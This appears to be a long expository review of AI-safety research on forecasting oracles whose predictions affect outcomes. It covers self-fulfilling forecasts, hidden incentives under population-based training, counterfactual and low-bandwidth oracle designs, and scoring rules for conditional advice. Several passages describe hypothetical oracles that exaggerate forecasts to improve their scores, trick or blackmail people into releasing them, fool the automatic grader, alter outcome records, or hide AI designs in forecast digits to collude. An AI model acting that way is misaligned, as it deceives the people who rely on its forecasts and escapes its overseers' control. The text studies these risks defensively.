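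The starting forecast largely explains the split. There is another fixed point at −2, with an error of only 1, but it is unstable. Forecasts that start below it, in the lowest 30% of the possible range, tend to fall. In both groups of runs, the error was lower in the early rounds than at the end. The deluded oracle never chose a forecast for its effect, but moving its forecasts toward the outcomes still led it to predict badly.

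Armstrong also tried two oracles that learned by comparing the errors of different forecasts. One could choose from only 11 whole numbers. It tried them all over 1,000 rounds, then kept repeating the one with the lowest average error. In about half of the runs it chose −2, the honest forecast, for which the outcome varies and the average error is 1. In the rest it chose −3, which is wrong every time but has the same average error, because the outcome is always −4.

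The other oracle could choose from 101 forecasts in steps of 0.1. Armstrong had included one forecast, 2.5, to represent cheating, such as tricking the reader or hacking the system, and had given it an error of zero. The oracle found this forecast and repeated it for the rest of the run. Armstrong invented the response function, so the percentages are not evidence about real forecasts. But all three oracles were in the same world and were scored the same way, so the differences in their behaviour came from how they learned and which forecasts they could choose.

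### Learning from the score

Some kinds of reinforcement learning resemble Armstrong's trial-and-error oracles. In a policy-gradient method, a model chooses its forecasts partly at random, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Treutlein and Hudson explain that this training takes into account the forecast's effect on the event, which ordinary training leaves out, because each score includes that effect. Q-learning can do the same by estimating the average score that follows each possible forecast and choosing the forecast with the best estimate. Neither method requires information about why readers react as they do.

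In the concert example, a model that sometimes printed 60% and sometimes 100% would have an average error of 0.24 with the first forecast and 0.20 with the second. That difference is small compared with the random variation in any single result, so the model would need more than 400 concerts with each forecast before it was reasonably clear which had the lower average error. A forecaster that answers a few live questions a week on unrelated subjects might therefore take years to learn to steer events, even if its training rewarded steering. It could learn faster if its influence were stronger or if it answered many similar questions.

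The reward for steering also disappears if the questions are old. Suppose developers use reinforcement learning on questions whose answers they already know. No forecast can change those answers, so a proper scoring rule rewards honesty. Whether training rewards steering depends on both the method and the questions:

| How the model learns | Old questions with known answers | New questions with readers who react |
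|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on each outcome | No reward for steering | No reward for steering |
| Reinforcing forecasts that score well | No reward for steering | Rewards steering |
| Keeping the models that score best | No reward for steering | Rewards steering |

### Selecting among whole models

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selection among models can teach them to exploit their influence. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change an algorithm causes in its own future data. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve a learner's performance, and "hidden" if the learner wouldn't learn that behaviour even with unlimited training. They worry that developers may unknowingly rely on an incentive staying hidden, and may reveal it by changing the training method.

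They designed two very simple tests so that any learner that could discover the incentive could easily act on it. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best forecast for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. The program passes if it doesn't exaggerate its forecast in this way, which would add about 0.25 to its squared error now but remove all the uncertainty about the other number next time.

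In the other test, a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, choosing to cooperate or defect in each round. Defecting adds half a point to its reward in the current round but subtracts one point in the next. A program that always cooperates gets 0 points a round, and one that always defects gets −½. The researchers trained the program to maximise only its current reward, so it should always defect. If it mostly cooperates, it is giving up current reward to increase its future reward, and it fails the test.

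Programs with ordinary training almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The task and the score stayed the same, but large populations often failed. Failures became more common as the population grew and as selection became more frequent. A large population is more likely to include a learner that happens to exploit its influence, and selection then copies it.

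Learners failed even when selection took place after every round. The researchers hypothesize that selection acts on a correlation between a learner's current and previous actions. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so it is already benefiting from that earlier cooperation. Because an established cooperator gets 0 while an established defector gets −½, selection can favour cooperators without taking future rounds into account.

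Krueger and colleagues checked this explanation by running Q-learning with no selection. The program mostly repeated its previous action, so its estimate of the reward for cooperating came mainly from rounds that followed cooperation. In 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time, and this persisted in much longer runs. It did so only when the researchers used a particular starting setup, which included one invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that setup, it always learned to defect. They also replaced population-based training with a method that reinforced total reward over an interval, and this produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round.

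Developers can make the same kind of selection without population-based training. Suppose a publisher tries two models on many banks like the one in the bank-run example. One predicts 90% and has an expected Brier score of 0.090, while the other predicts 100% and has an expected score of 0.054. If the publisher keeps the model with the better record, it will keep the one that exaggerates, even if neither model's training rewarded influence.

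### A recommender that changes its audience

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A model predicts which article each visitor will click and uses the prediction to choose the top story. Seeing that story makes visitors more interested in its topic. The more a type of user likes the top story, the more often users of that type come back. The model can therefore become more accurate by learning what visitors like, by changing what they like, or by changing who visits.

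The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without it, each with 20 learners. With population-based training, the models became accurate sooner. Users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user.

Some of this change was inevitable, because the simulation's rules made the audience shift under any model. Comparing models with the same accuracy gives better evidence. Above 60% accuracy, the models trained with selection changed their audience more than those trained without it, but at low accuracy they changed it less. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the incentive can affect only fairly good predictors.

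The paper describes the simulation as an extremely crude representation of reality. The results also depended on all types of user being about equally common at the start, and on the mix of users changing faster than their interests. The experiment shows that a common training method can make a recommender change its audience more, but it does not estimate how much this happens on real sites.

One proposed remedy is context swapping. Each learner gets a copy of the environment, and the learners rotate among the copies after every round. If a learner cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit then goes to the next learner in that copy, a competitor. In both simple tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training, and it stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation. It worked less well when there were only ten learners and selection happened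 after every round, and learners in that setup still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping didn't work on the simulated news site, where the audience changed about as much as before and models trained without selection learned more slowly. Each copy of the site had developed a different audience, so a good prediction in one could be bad in another. The method also needs copies of the world that don't affect one another, which would be hard to find for a forecaster of national elections.

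### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski explored many of these arguments in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), about a machine built to make accurate forecasts. An intern notices that several answers to the same question might each come true if the machine gave them, so it would have to choose among them somehow. The story also suggests that the machine might favour futures that are terrible but easy to forecast. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes the story's description of a boot stamping on a face forever as "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

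A mathematician in the story argues that the machine only adjusts its answers towards what has happened, rather than searching for the future that would score best, so it might settle on a self-fulfilling forecast or keep cycling between forecasts. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders profit from knowing things that others don't. A trader can create such knowledge by betting on something unlikely and then making it happen. If the parts of a neural network compete for credit in a similar way, they might gain by making the world harder for the other parts to predict. That would push the machine towards causing surprising events instead of predictable ones.

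In the story, a cluster of connections inside the machine has also started to think strategically. Training keeps this cluster because it produces useful forecasts, although the cluster sometimes distorts them for other purposes. This is the inner optimizer from Demski's essay. Demski doesn't endorse any one character's view and has said he is very uncertain about all of this.

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, suggested that a forecasting machine probably wouldn't recognise itself. Its model of the world might include a device called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate forecasts, but the machine wouldn't connect that device with the forecast it was working out. Maxwell compared it to a student of neuroscience, who has a brain but still has to learn how brains work. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, disagreed, arguing that training favours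 simple solutions and that if a network needed to model the device, reusing its own prediction machinery would be simpler than storing a second copy. Maxwell replied that the training data usually contain no information about the model being trained.

### Searching for a plausible future

Later that year, Maxwell argued in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* that a system could produce self-fulfilling forecasts without modelling itself. Suppose a system makes forecasts by drafting a story about the future and revising it until the story is as plausible as possible. When it forecasts what will happen to a bank, its story includes a famous forecaster whom depositors trust and whose predictions nearly always come true.

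Given the famous forecaster's record, a draft looks implausible if the forecaster predicts calm and the bank then fails, or predicts a run and nothing happens. The system will tend to revise or reject such drafts, which leaves stories where depositors make the forecast come true. The forecaster might be a different AI system or the system itself, which doesn't need to know that it is the forecaster.

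Maxwell noticed that beam search could have the same result. This method generates text by extending many partial texts and discarding the least probable. If the texts contain different forecasts by the famous forecaster, the search will tend to discard those in which the forecast turns out false. He acknowledged that a search based on small revisions might not find a self-fulfilling story, because changing the forecast to match the events can make the events less plausible. Such a story would still be among the most plausible, so a good enough search would tend to find one.

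A search of this kind favours self-fulfilling stories because they are plausible, so it won't necessarily pick the forecast with the best score. But Demski pointed out that a system that explicitly looks for self-fulfilling forecasts must somehow choose between them. Whatever determines that choice also helps determine what happens.

He gave another example in which no one is looking for a self-fulfilling forecast. A man often asks a machine what he is going to do, and usually does what it predicts if he can see how. This makes his behaviour slightly more regular. The machine learns the new pattern, and its next forecasts make him more regular still. The forecasts that persist are the ones he is most likely to act on when he hears them.

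### From old questions to real influence

Developers can remove the reward for steering by training only on old questions, but this doesn't determine what the model will do when people start to act on its forecasts. In another essay, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein observe that historical data contain no cases where the model's own forecast affected the outcome. A model that forecasts what will happen once people have read its answer would therefore do as well on old questions as one that forecasts what would happen if it gave no answer. A model that steers whenever it can would also do equally well, because its forecasts can't affect past events.

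Hudson and Treutlein would prefer a "consequence-blind" oracle, which chooses its forecast without taking the forecast's effects into account. They think training is unlikely to produce one by default, and they don't know how to make it more likely. They are more hopeful about myopia, where the oracle chooses each forecast to be as accurate as possible, without regard to its other forecasts. They find it at least plausible that many training methods lead to myopia by default.

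In a comment on Maxwell's essay, Lukas Finnveden agreed that a model trained only on data it can't affect, and then left unchanged, probably wouldn't find self-fulfilling forecasts. But he expected that enough training on live questions would eventually produce a model that does, because training would reward the accuracy of those forecasts.

A myopic forecaster might still steer events. It wouldn't exaggerate on Monday to make Tuesday's question easier, but the false forecast of a 100% chance of a bank run improves its score on that same question. The two simple tests by Krueger and colleagues check only whether a learner gives up reward now to gain more later, so a learner could pass both and still steer the outcome of a single question.

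In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose using large language models safely by treating them as predictors of text. For example, a user could ask a model to predict what a researcher would write after a year's work on a problem. They assume that the model is myopic, meaning that it chooses each output to be the best prediction possible, and not to make later predictions easier. They are fairly optimistic about this because prediction is a simple goal, and they know of no other goal that would be easier to instil through training.

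They don't claim that all language models work this way. Training on text might instead produce a loose collection of rules of thumb, or an agent that tries to maximise its long-run accuracy. They write that someone who knows only that a model was trained to predict can't safely do anything with it, because it could behave in any way outside its training data. They are also unsure whether their description fits models further trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward depends on people's ratings of the answers.

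Neither Armstrong nor Krueger and colleagues tested a language model, so their experiments don't show whether one trained by reinforcement learning on forecasting questions would steer events. Armstrong's oracles only compared or averaged past results, and the simulated news site used a small network with one hidden layer of 100 units. A language model's training text includes material on bank runs and scoring rules, so it might be able to work out the effect of a forecast without hundreds of trials.

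Researchers could test for this by training two copies of a model on the same live questions with the same scoring rule. People would see one copy's forecasts before the event and the other's only afterwards. If only the first copy learned to exaggerate, that would be good evidence that its influence was the cause. Researchers could also test a model trained only on old questions by describing the concert to it, including how readers react, and asking what forecast it would publish. An answer of 100% instead of the honest 60% would suggest steering, though researchers would have to rule out an arithmetic mistake.

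## The counterfactual oracle, scored only when nobody reads its answer

A forecaster can steer an event to improve its score only if people react to the forecast before the event happens. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a "counterfactual oracle" that is scored only when nobody reads its answer. Most of the time people do read the answer, and the oracle then gets no score, however accurate the answer is.

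An oracle might do something worse than slant a forecast, such as use its answers to trick, bribe or blackmail people into giving it more control. Nobody knows how persuasive a future system could be, so the counterfactual oracle is designed for the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would lead to the oracle's release and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that simply maximises its reward would then give that answer, whatever the question was.

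### How the design works

People could protect themselves by always switching the oracle off before they read its answer. It would then gain nothing by manipulating them, but it would also gain nothing by answering well, so its answers would be useless. The counterfactual oracle avoids this with a random draw. Each question goes through these steps:

1. People ask about something they can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months' time.
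2. The oracle gives its answer without knowing how the draw will turn out.
3. Usually the draw releases the answer. The oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote.
4. Occasionally the draw hides the answer, and nobody ever reads it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the outcome, looks it up in a source that people chose in advance, and pays a reward that depends on how close the answer was.

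If a released answer persuades somebody to free the oracle, this happens after the oracle has received its score of zero and shut down. The oracle's answers stay useful because it does not know the result of the draw. If it knew that people would read a particular answer, a true answer would score no higher than a false one.

### Why it pays to forecast the unread outcome

Suppose the draw hides the answer with probability *h*, and the automatic system uses the squared error as a penalty. Write *F* for the quantity people ask about and *o* for the oracle's answer. The expected reward is

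−*h* × E[(*F* − *o*)² | hidden] + (1 − *h*) × 0.

The second part is zero whatever the oracle answers, so only the first part affects which answer is best. If *m* is the average value of *F* on hidden occasions and *v* is its variance, the first part equals

−*h* × [(*o* − *m*)² + *v*].

As in the formula for the Brier score, the second term measures how unpredictable the event is. The newspaper's AI in the bank-run example could shrink this term by making a run nearly certain. The counterfactual oracle can't, because *o* is scored only when nobody reads it, so *m* and *v* are the same for every answer. The best answer is therefore *o* = *m*, the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument holds for any proper scoring rule.

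Suppose the chance of a bank run is 50% if the newspaper doesn't print the oracle's forecast. When the forecast is hidden, 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 and 100% has one of 0.50, so exaggerating the risk makes the score worse. Depositors may still react to the forecasts they read, but those forecasts aren't scored, so the reaction can't improve the oracle's score.

The probability *h* multiplies the whole reward, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. But a smaller *h* slows the oracle's learning. If the draw hides one answer in twenty, the oracle gets feedback on only about 50 of every 1,000 questions.

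### Twenty-six companies

To illustrate the design, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, the first company makes a profit of 25, the second makes 24, and so on down to zero. If investors and customers read it, each company makes 70% of that profit plus 60% of its forecast profit. The network learned only from occasions when nobody read the forecast.

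The twentieth company, for example, makes a profit of 6 when nobody reads the forecast, so the network learns to forecast 6. When people read that forecast, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast *x* that stays correct after people read it must satisfy *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*, so *x* = 10.5.

The network's error fell to zero when its forecast was hidden, but not when the forecast was published, because the network was predicting the profit a company would have made if nobody had read the forecast. Once fully trained, it understates the actual profit after every published forecast by 30% of that amount. If the questions cover all the companies equally, the mean squared error of its published forecasts is about 19.

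The oracle's answer of 6 is the profit the company would earn without the forecast. It doesn't show that the company will earn 7.8 now that people have read the forecast, or that it would have earned 10.5 if the oracle had announced 10.5. An investor who takes the 6 for an ordinary forecast will undervalue the company. An investor who knew how strongly people react could correct for this, but the oracle doesn't provide that information. If the investor then published the corrected figure of 7.8, the profit would rise to about 8.9, so the correction would also be too low.

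The forecasts still rank the companies correctly, because reading a forecast raises each company's profit by the same 30%. Real companies may differ in how much they depend on investors' confidence, and then the order could be wrong too.

This experiment doesn't test whether the design prevents steering. The profit follows exactly from the forecast, so even an oracle scored on forecasts that people read could get a perfect score by announcing 10.5. Armstrong's later simulation with the "deluded" oracle, in which he also ran a counterfactual oracle, comes a little closer. In one round out of ten, the program published a zero in place of the counterfactual oracle's forecast, and the oracle learned only from those rounds. It soon settled on 1, the true average outcome when the published forecast is zero.

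The cheating forecast of 2.5 works only if people read it, and this oracle is scored only when nobody does, so that forecast would not have improved its score. But the oracle only averaged past outcomes and could not search for a cheat, so the simulation shows which forecasts the reward favors, not how a more capable system would behave.

### A forecast for a world the reader isn't in

Heitzig's objection to such answers applies as soon as people ask the question, because they were always going to read the reply. How much this matters depends on why they asked.

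Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, observes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to be self-defeating. For example, a regulator who learns that a bank has a 50% chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast can use that number to decide whether to step in. The answer has been useful if the regulator steps in and there is no run.

A factory manager who has to decide how much to produce after the profit forecast comes out needs the 7.8, since the 6 is only a starting point for her. From a range of 6 to 10.5, made by analogy with Heitzig's method, she would at least learn that the forecast itself could make a large difference.

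The Scientist AI programme has considered both kinds of question. According to Heitzig, Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2024 that people ask an oracle only counterfactual questions. Two years later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* required fixed points.

### What has to happen on the hidden occasions

The quality of the answers people read depends on how well the hidden answers are scored. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. Doctors have to try the treatment even when the draw hides the oracle's answer, because otherwise the automatic system has no result to score the answer against, and nothing rewards the oracle for answering well. People also have to manage without the hidden answers, even when they badly need them. Hiding fewer answers makes this rarer, but the oracle then learns more slowly.

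They also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question. Suppose that whenever the draw hides the first oracle's answer about the twentieth company, an investor asks another counterfactual oracle and publishes its forecast. The second oracle forecasts 6, so the profit becomes 7.8. The first oracle is scored only in these cases, so it learns to forecast about 7.8.

People want to know what the profit would be if both oracles' answers stayed hidden, but the first oracle's reward depends only on what happens when its own answer is hidden. If people read the second oracle's answer, the first is no longer predicting the profit without a forecast. The rule against second opinions may be hard to enforce, since the people who ask the oracle can't control whom everybody else consults.

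The automatic scoring system is another weak point, because every hidden answer goes into it. If it uses a language model to mark long written answers, an oracle might find wording that earns full marks without being accurate. A program that compares a number with a published share price is much harder to fool, but it can handle only simple questions. The source of the outcome data has to be secure too, or the oracle could earn its reward by getting the record changed.

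### Hostile messages from the hidden world

In a 2019 post called *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask these oracles. One entry proposed asking the oracle to predict a message from people a week in the future. If the draw hides the oracle's answer, people wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. Usually the answer isn't hidden, and people can read the oracle's prediction of that message a week early.

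The person who proposed this also pointed out a danger. Somebody might build a hostile AI during the hidden week, and it might take control. It would then write the message, and could write one that tricks readers into building it sooner. An oracle that predicted this message correctly would deliver it, when people do read its answer, to a world where no such AI existed yet. If several oracles' forecasts covered overlapping periods, each could pass the message back to the one before, so a message from an AI decades in the future might reach the present even if none of the oracles had bad intentions.

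Another commenter replied that the hostile AI would have to be willing to spend effort in its own world to take over a different one. One proposal from the discussion was to break the chain by having people stop using oracles after each hidden answer, for as many days as the forecast covers. A hostile AI could still send a message back by a single step. Armstrong suggested other precautions, such as forecasting only a few minutes ahead, but he saw no clean solution.

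*Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes a second problem. Suppose two counterfactual oracles have separate draws, and each includes in its answer the design of a new AI that would give the other oracle the highest possible reward. An oracle's reward is zero when people read its answer, so it gains nothing if they build the AI it designed. It gains when the draw hides its answer and people build the AI that the other oracle designed.

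If each oracle expects the other to reason as it does, both may include the design. They could put it in the last digits of a forecast, where it would hardly affect accuracy. A commenter on the post points out that building only one oracle might not help, because it couldn't be sure that it was the only one.

Armstrong concedes that such cooperation would defeat the oracle's design. He adds that oracles capable of cooperating might not do so, depending on how they make decisions, what rewards they get and what precautions people take. The scheme also requires people to find the AI's design in the message, build the AI and let it take over before the forecast period ends. This seems unlikely for a system that forecasts company profits, and rounding each forecast to a whole number would leave no room for the message. But the objection is serious for Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, which they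 meant to be safe however intelligent the oracle is.

### Doing without the reward, or without real hidden occasions

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong whether the oracle needed a reward. Armstrong concluded that it would be enough to have a program that only predicts the next entry in a record. The record contains past forecasts and outcomes, with a mark wherever the draw hid the forecast. To give a counterfactual answer, the program predicts the next outcome assuming the mark has just appeared.

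For the twentieth company, it would answer 6. Without that assumption, it would give a self-fulfilling forecast, close to 10.5. Armstrong suggested comparing the two answers to see how much room the forecast gives for manipulation.

A commenter on the contest wondered whether this was just a roundabout way of doing ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known outcomes. Supervised learning doesn't reward a forecaster for its influence, as the earlier comparison of training methods showed, but it does fit the forecaster to whatever outcomes it gets. If the company network trained on outcomes that its readers had influenced, it would learn to forecast 10.5 for the twentieth company. Hiding some forecasts therefore changes what a forecaster learns, even with a training method that never rewards steering.

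Holtman keeps the reward but removes the need to actually hide any answers. His oracle plans using a model of the world in which people always see a blank screen instead of its answer. It works out which answer would best predict the outcome in that model, then shows that answer to people in the real world.

The oracle has to learn what people do when they see a blank screen, but in the real world they never see one. Holtman suggests using occasions when people asked about something else. To learn what a company earns without a forecast, the oracle could use data from months when people asked only about rainfall, because a rainfall forecast contains no information about the company.

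This works only if those months were otherwise similar. If people tend to ask about a company when it is in trouble, the other months will make it look too healthy. A random draw avoids that bias, as it does in a randomised trial. Holtman's version also still has the second-oracle problem, since people in the model might respond to the blank screen by consulting another oracle.

### Choosing from a short list

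Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but makes the oracle choose from a list that people are confident is harmless. In the extreme case, it can say only yes or no. For longer answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allowing only shorter ones. Armstrong's trial-and-error oracle was of this type. It could choose only from 11 whole numbers, so it never found the cheating forecast of 2.5.

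A low-bandwidth oracle gets its reward after people have read its answer, so it can still increase its reward by influencing the outcome. Suppose people ask which of 26 companies will make the largest profit, and being named raises a company's profit by 30%. The oracle's reward ranges from 1 if the company it names comes first to 0 if that company comes last.

Without an answer from the oracle, the first company would win with a profit of 25. If the oracle names the second company, that company's profit rises from 24 to 31.2 and it wins instead. The same is true of each company down to the sixth, whose profit would rise from 20 to 26. The oracle gets the full reward for naming any of these six, and its choice decides which of them wins.

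If being named raised a company's profit by only 3%, the second company's profit would rise to about 24.7, still below the first's. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the oracle's output doesn't change which answer is best. This question is top answer preserving with the 3% effect but not with the 30% effect. They consider a low-bandwidth oracle least suitable where it can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. People therefore need some idea of how strong the oracle's influence is before deciding what to ask.

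The oracle must also aim only at the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are each harmless but together form a dangerous message. Two oracles could do the same. Suppose people think that messages of up to five bits (32 possible answers) are safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second, but the combined message would be ten bits long. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can check the first half, and reward the first oracle for it, before they run the second oracle.

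### Questions that suit each design

Armstrong reminded people entering his contest that every question must come with an automatic way of checking the answer. "What will this share cost in three months?" meets this requirement, but "Which research team should we fund?" doesn't, because when the oracle's answer is hidden, nobody knows which team it chose.

The *Contest* post describes a way round this. People commit in advance that if the draw hides the answer, they will fund two randomly chosen teams for a year and compare the results. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently outperform a random rival. A low-bandwidth oracle can answer a similar question more directly. People fund the team it names and a random one for a year, then reward the oracle if they judge that its choice did better. The judges could easily be biased if they knew which team the oracle had picked.

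According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best questions for a counterfactual oracle asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Wei Dai won the prize for this design. One such proposal had the oracle predict the best posts that would appear on an AI safety forum over some future period. When the predictions are hidden, researchers write their posts as usual and a program measures how similar the predictions are to the real posts. Otherwise, researchers can read the predicted posts straight away.

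The answer describes a world without the forecast, which is an advantage here because readers want the posts that researchers would have written on their own. But a whole post is long enough to contain a hidden message, and the oracle might learn to fool the program that measures similarity. A commenter also asked what would happen if another AI had written some of the posts to manipulate people. The reply was to use a private forum for a safety research team instead.

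A good question for a low-bandwidth oracle is one whose outcome the oracle's answer can't affect, such as which of ten sealed samples contains lead. It would be a bad idea to ask which of ten shares will rise most next week, because investors may buy whichever share the oracle names.

The counterfactual oracle is a poor guide to treatment decisions if people ask it only how a patient will do. If the hospital in the radiotherapy example kept giving every patient radiotherapy whenever the draw hid a forecast, the oracle would learn only how patients do with radiotherapy, and its forecasts could mislead doctors just as the original model did. To also teach the oracle how patients do without radiotherapy, doctors would have to choose the treatment at random whenever the forecast was hidden.

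## An adviser who forecasts the result of each option

A doctor deciding whether to give a treatment needs to know how the patient will do with it and without it. Each answer is a conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if the doctor chooses a given option. Such forecasts also seem to solve the problem of influence, because a forecast usually changes an event by changing what somebody does, and here that action is already part of the question.

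The forecasts can still influence the outcome by affecting which option is chosen. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If a model gives a single forecast of 90%, the unit provides extra care and the chance drops to 20%. If it forecasts 20%, the unit doesn't provide extra care and the chance is 90%. A model that optimizes its expected Brier score, where lower is better, will forecast exactly 70%, the highest forecast that doesn't trigger extra care. Its expected score is then 0.13, while any forecast that triggered the care would score worse than 0.41.

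Suppose the unit asks for two conditional forecasts. An honest model forecasts a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it, so the unit provides the care. But the model can get a better score by falsely forecasting a risk above 90% with extra care. The unit then withholds the care, and the forecast of 90% without it is accurate. The expected Brier score is 0.09, compared with 0.16 for honest forecasts, because whether a patient dies is easier to predict when the risk is 90% than when it is 20%.

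### A lie that nobody can check

Othman and Sandholm (2010) analysed this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*. In their example, a client has two options, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 25% chance, and takes the one the adviser forecasts is more likely to succeed. The adviser knows both chances and earns a logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to what happened. These scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

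If the adviser is honest, the client takes option 1 and the adviser's expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.693. Suppose the adviser instead reports 20% for option 1 and the true 25% for option 2. The client takes option 2, and the adviser's expected score is

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The lie improves the adviser's score and halves the client's chance of success. The client can check only the forecast for option 2, which was honest. After a hundred such decisions, the adviser's record would look perfectly calibrated.

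The adviser gains by understating option 1's prospects, but not by overstating option 2's. If it reported 51% for option 2, the client would take that option and then score the false forecast. The adviser's expected score would be −0.703, slightly worse than if it had reported honestly.

The client can lose much more than this. If one option has a 90% chance of success and the other has a 5% chance, the failure of the second is easier to predict than the success of the first, so the adviser scores best by claiming that the 90% option has almost no chance. But if the chances are 90% and 60%, the adviser and the client both prefer the first option.

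Othman and Sandholm proved that, under four conditions, no scoring rule guarantees that the adviser does best by forecasting the best option honestly and letting the client take it. The conditions are that there is one adviser, the client always takes the option that looks best, the client sees only the result of that option, and the scoring rule is symmetric, meaning that it treats all outcomes alike, whichever of them the client wants. The main remedies each give up one of these conditions.

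### Betting on each option

The same problem affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a decision market as a set of conditional prediction markets, where traders forecast the result of each option, and a rule for turning their forecasts into a decision. In Hanson's version, the organiser cancels the bets on every option it doesn't take.

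*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash et al., 2011) describes a project manager who must hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader believes the true chances are 70% and 80%. The trader can profit only by correcting the forecast for A, but that bet counts only if the manager hires A. So the trader lowers the forecast for B to below 70%. The manager hires A, the trader profits, and the project has a 70% chance of finishing on time instead of 80%.

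This trick is safest for whoever trades last. If another trader restores the forecast for B to 80% before the market closes, the manager hires B and the first trader can expect to lose money on the false forecast. But Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring rule can give every trader a reason to be honest in a market where the organiser always chooses the option that looks best.

### Choosing at random

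Chen and colleagues have the client choose partly at random. The client can strongly favour the option that looks best, but must give every option some chance of being chosen. The client then divides the adviser's score by the probability given to the chosen option.

Suppose the client in Othman and Sandholm's example takes the better-looking option 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. The score for the unlikely option is multiplied by ten, which offsets its one-in-ten chance of being chosen. The adviser's expected score is therefore the sum of its expected scores for the two options, whichever one the client favours. Honest reporting gives an expected score of −0.693 − 0.562, or −1.255. Reporting 20% for option 1 gives −1.479, so lying no longer improves the adviser's expected score.

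An adviser can have a strict reason to be honest about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Suppose the client will never take option 2, and two advisers differ only in whether they give it a 25% or a 60% chance of success. They expect the same score from any given report, so no scoring rule can give both of them a strict reason to report their true estimates.

Under this method, a client with a 10% chance of taking the worse option succeeds 47.5% of the time instead of 50%. Reducing that chance to 1% brings the success rate close to 50%, but the client must then multiply the score by 100 whenever the worse option comes up. Chen and colleagues show that the most the client might have to pay grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

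Some options are also too bad to take at random. A hospital that promised to withhold life-saving care from one patient in a thousand might well break its promise, and an adviser who expected this could safely lie about the care. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probability that they will choose each option, and that an AI model would need a vast amount of training data to learn from options that are almost never taken.

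*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes avoiding random choice by scoring forecasts of something the client can observe for every option. For example, a company choosing among product lines could ask its adviser how a test panel will rate each one. The panel rates them all, so the company can score every forecast and still always choose the option that looks best. The adviser then has a reason to forecast the ratings honestly, but those forecasts help the company only as far as the ratings predict sales.

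### Paying for success

A client who gives up symmetry can keep a single adviser and always take the option with the highest forecast chance of success. Suppose an adviser who forecasts a chance *p* for the chosen option earns 2*p* − *p*² if it succeeds and loses *p*² if it fails. If the true chance is *q*, the expected payment is 2*pq* − *p*². This is highest when *p* = *q*, so an honest forecast earns the adviser the most, an average of *q*². That average is 0.25 for option 1, which has a 0.5 chance of success, and 0.0625 for option 2, which has a 0.25 chance. The adviser therefore wants the client to take the option more likely to succeed.

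Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that the adviser can choose the option itself and receive payment in proportion to the value of the result. This is straightforward for a company that cares only about profit, but a hospital would have to decide how much survival is worth compared with side effects, and a government would face harder choices still. Hudson thinks the need to put a value on results defeats much of the purpose in AI safety, where specifying everything people value is one of the main difficulties. If people judge the result afterwards instead, the adviser may gain from results that change their values or interfere with their judgement.

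A recommendation alone also leaves out the probabilities, which can be useful in themselves. The client could get them from a second adviser, who forecasts the result of following the first adviser's recommendation but has no influence on the choice. An ordinary proper scoring rule would then reward the second adviser for honesty, even if the two advisers had different information. The client would still have to put a value on the possible results in order to pay the first adviser.

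### Scoring two advisers against each other

Hudson's remedy keeps the symmetric scoring rule and the deterministic choice but uses at least two advisers. Each adviser's score is its own accuracy score minus the average of the others' scores for the chosen option:

*S*₁ = *s*(*p*₁, *q*) − *s*(*p*₂, *q*).

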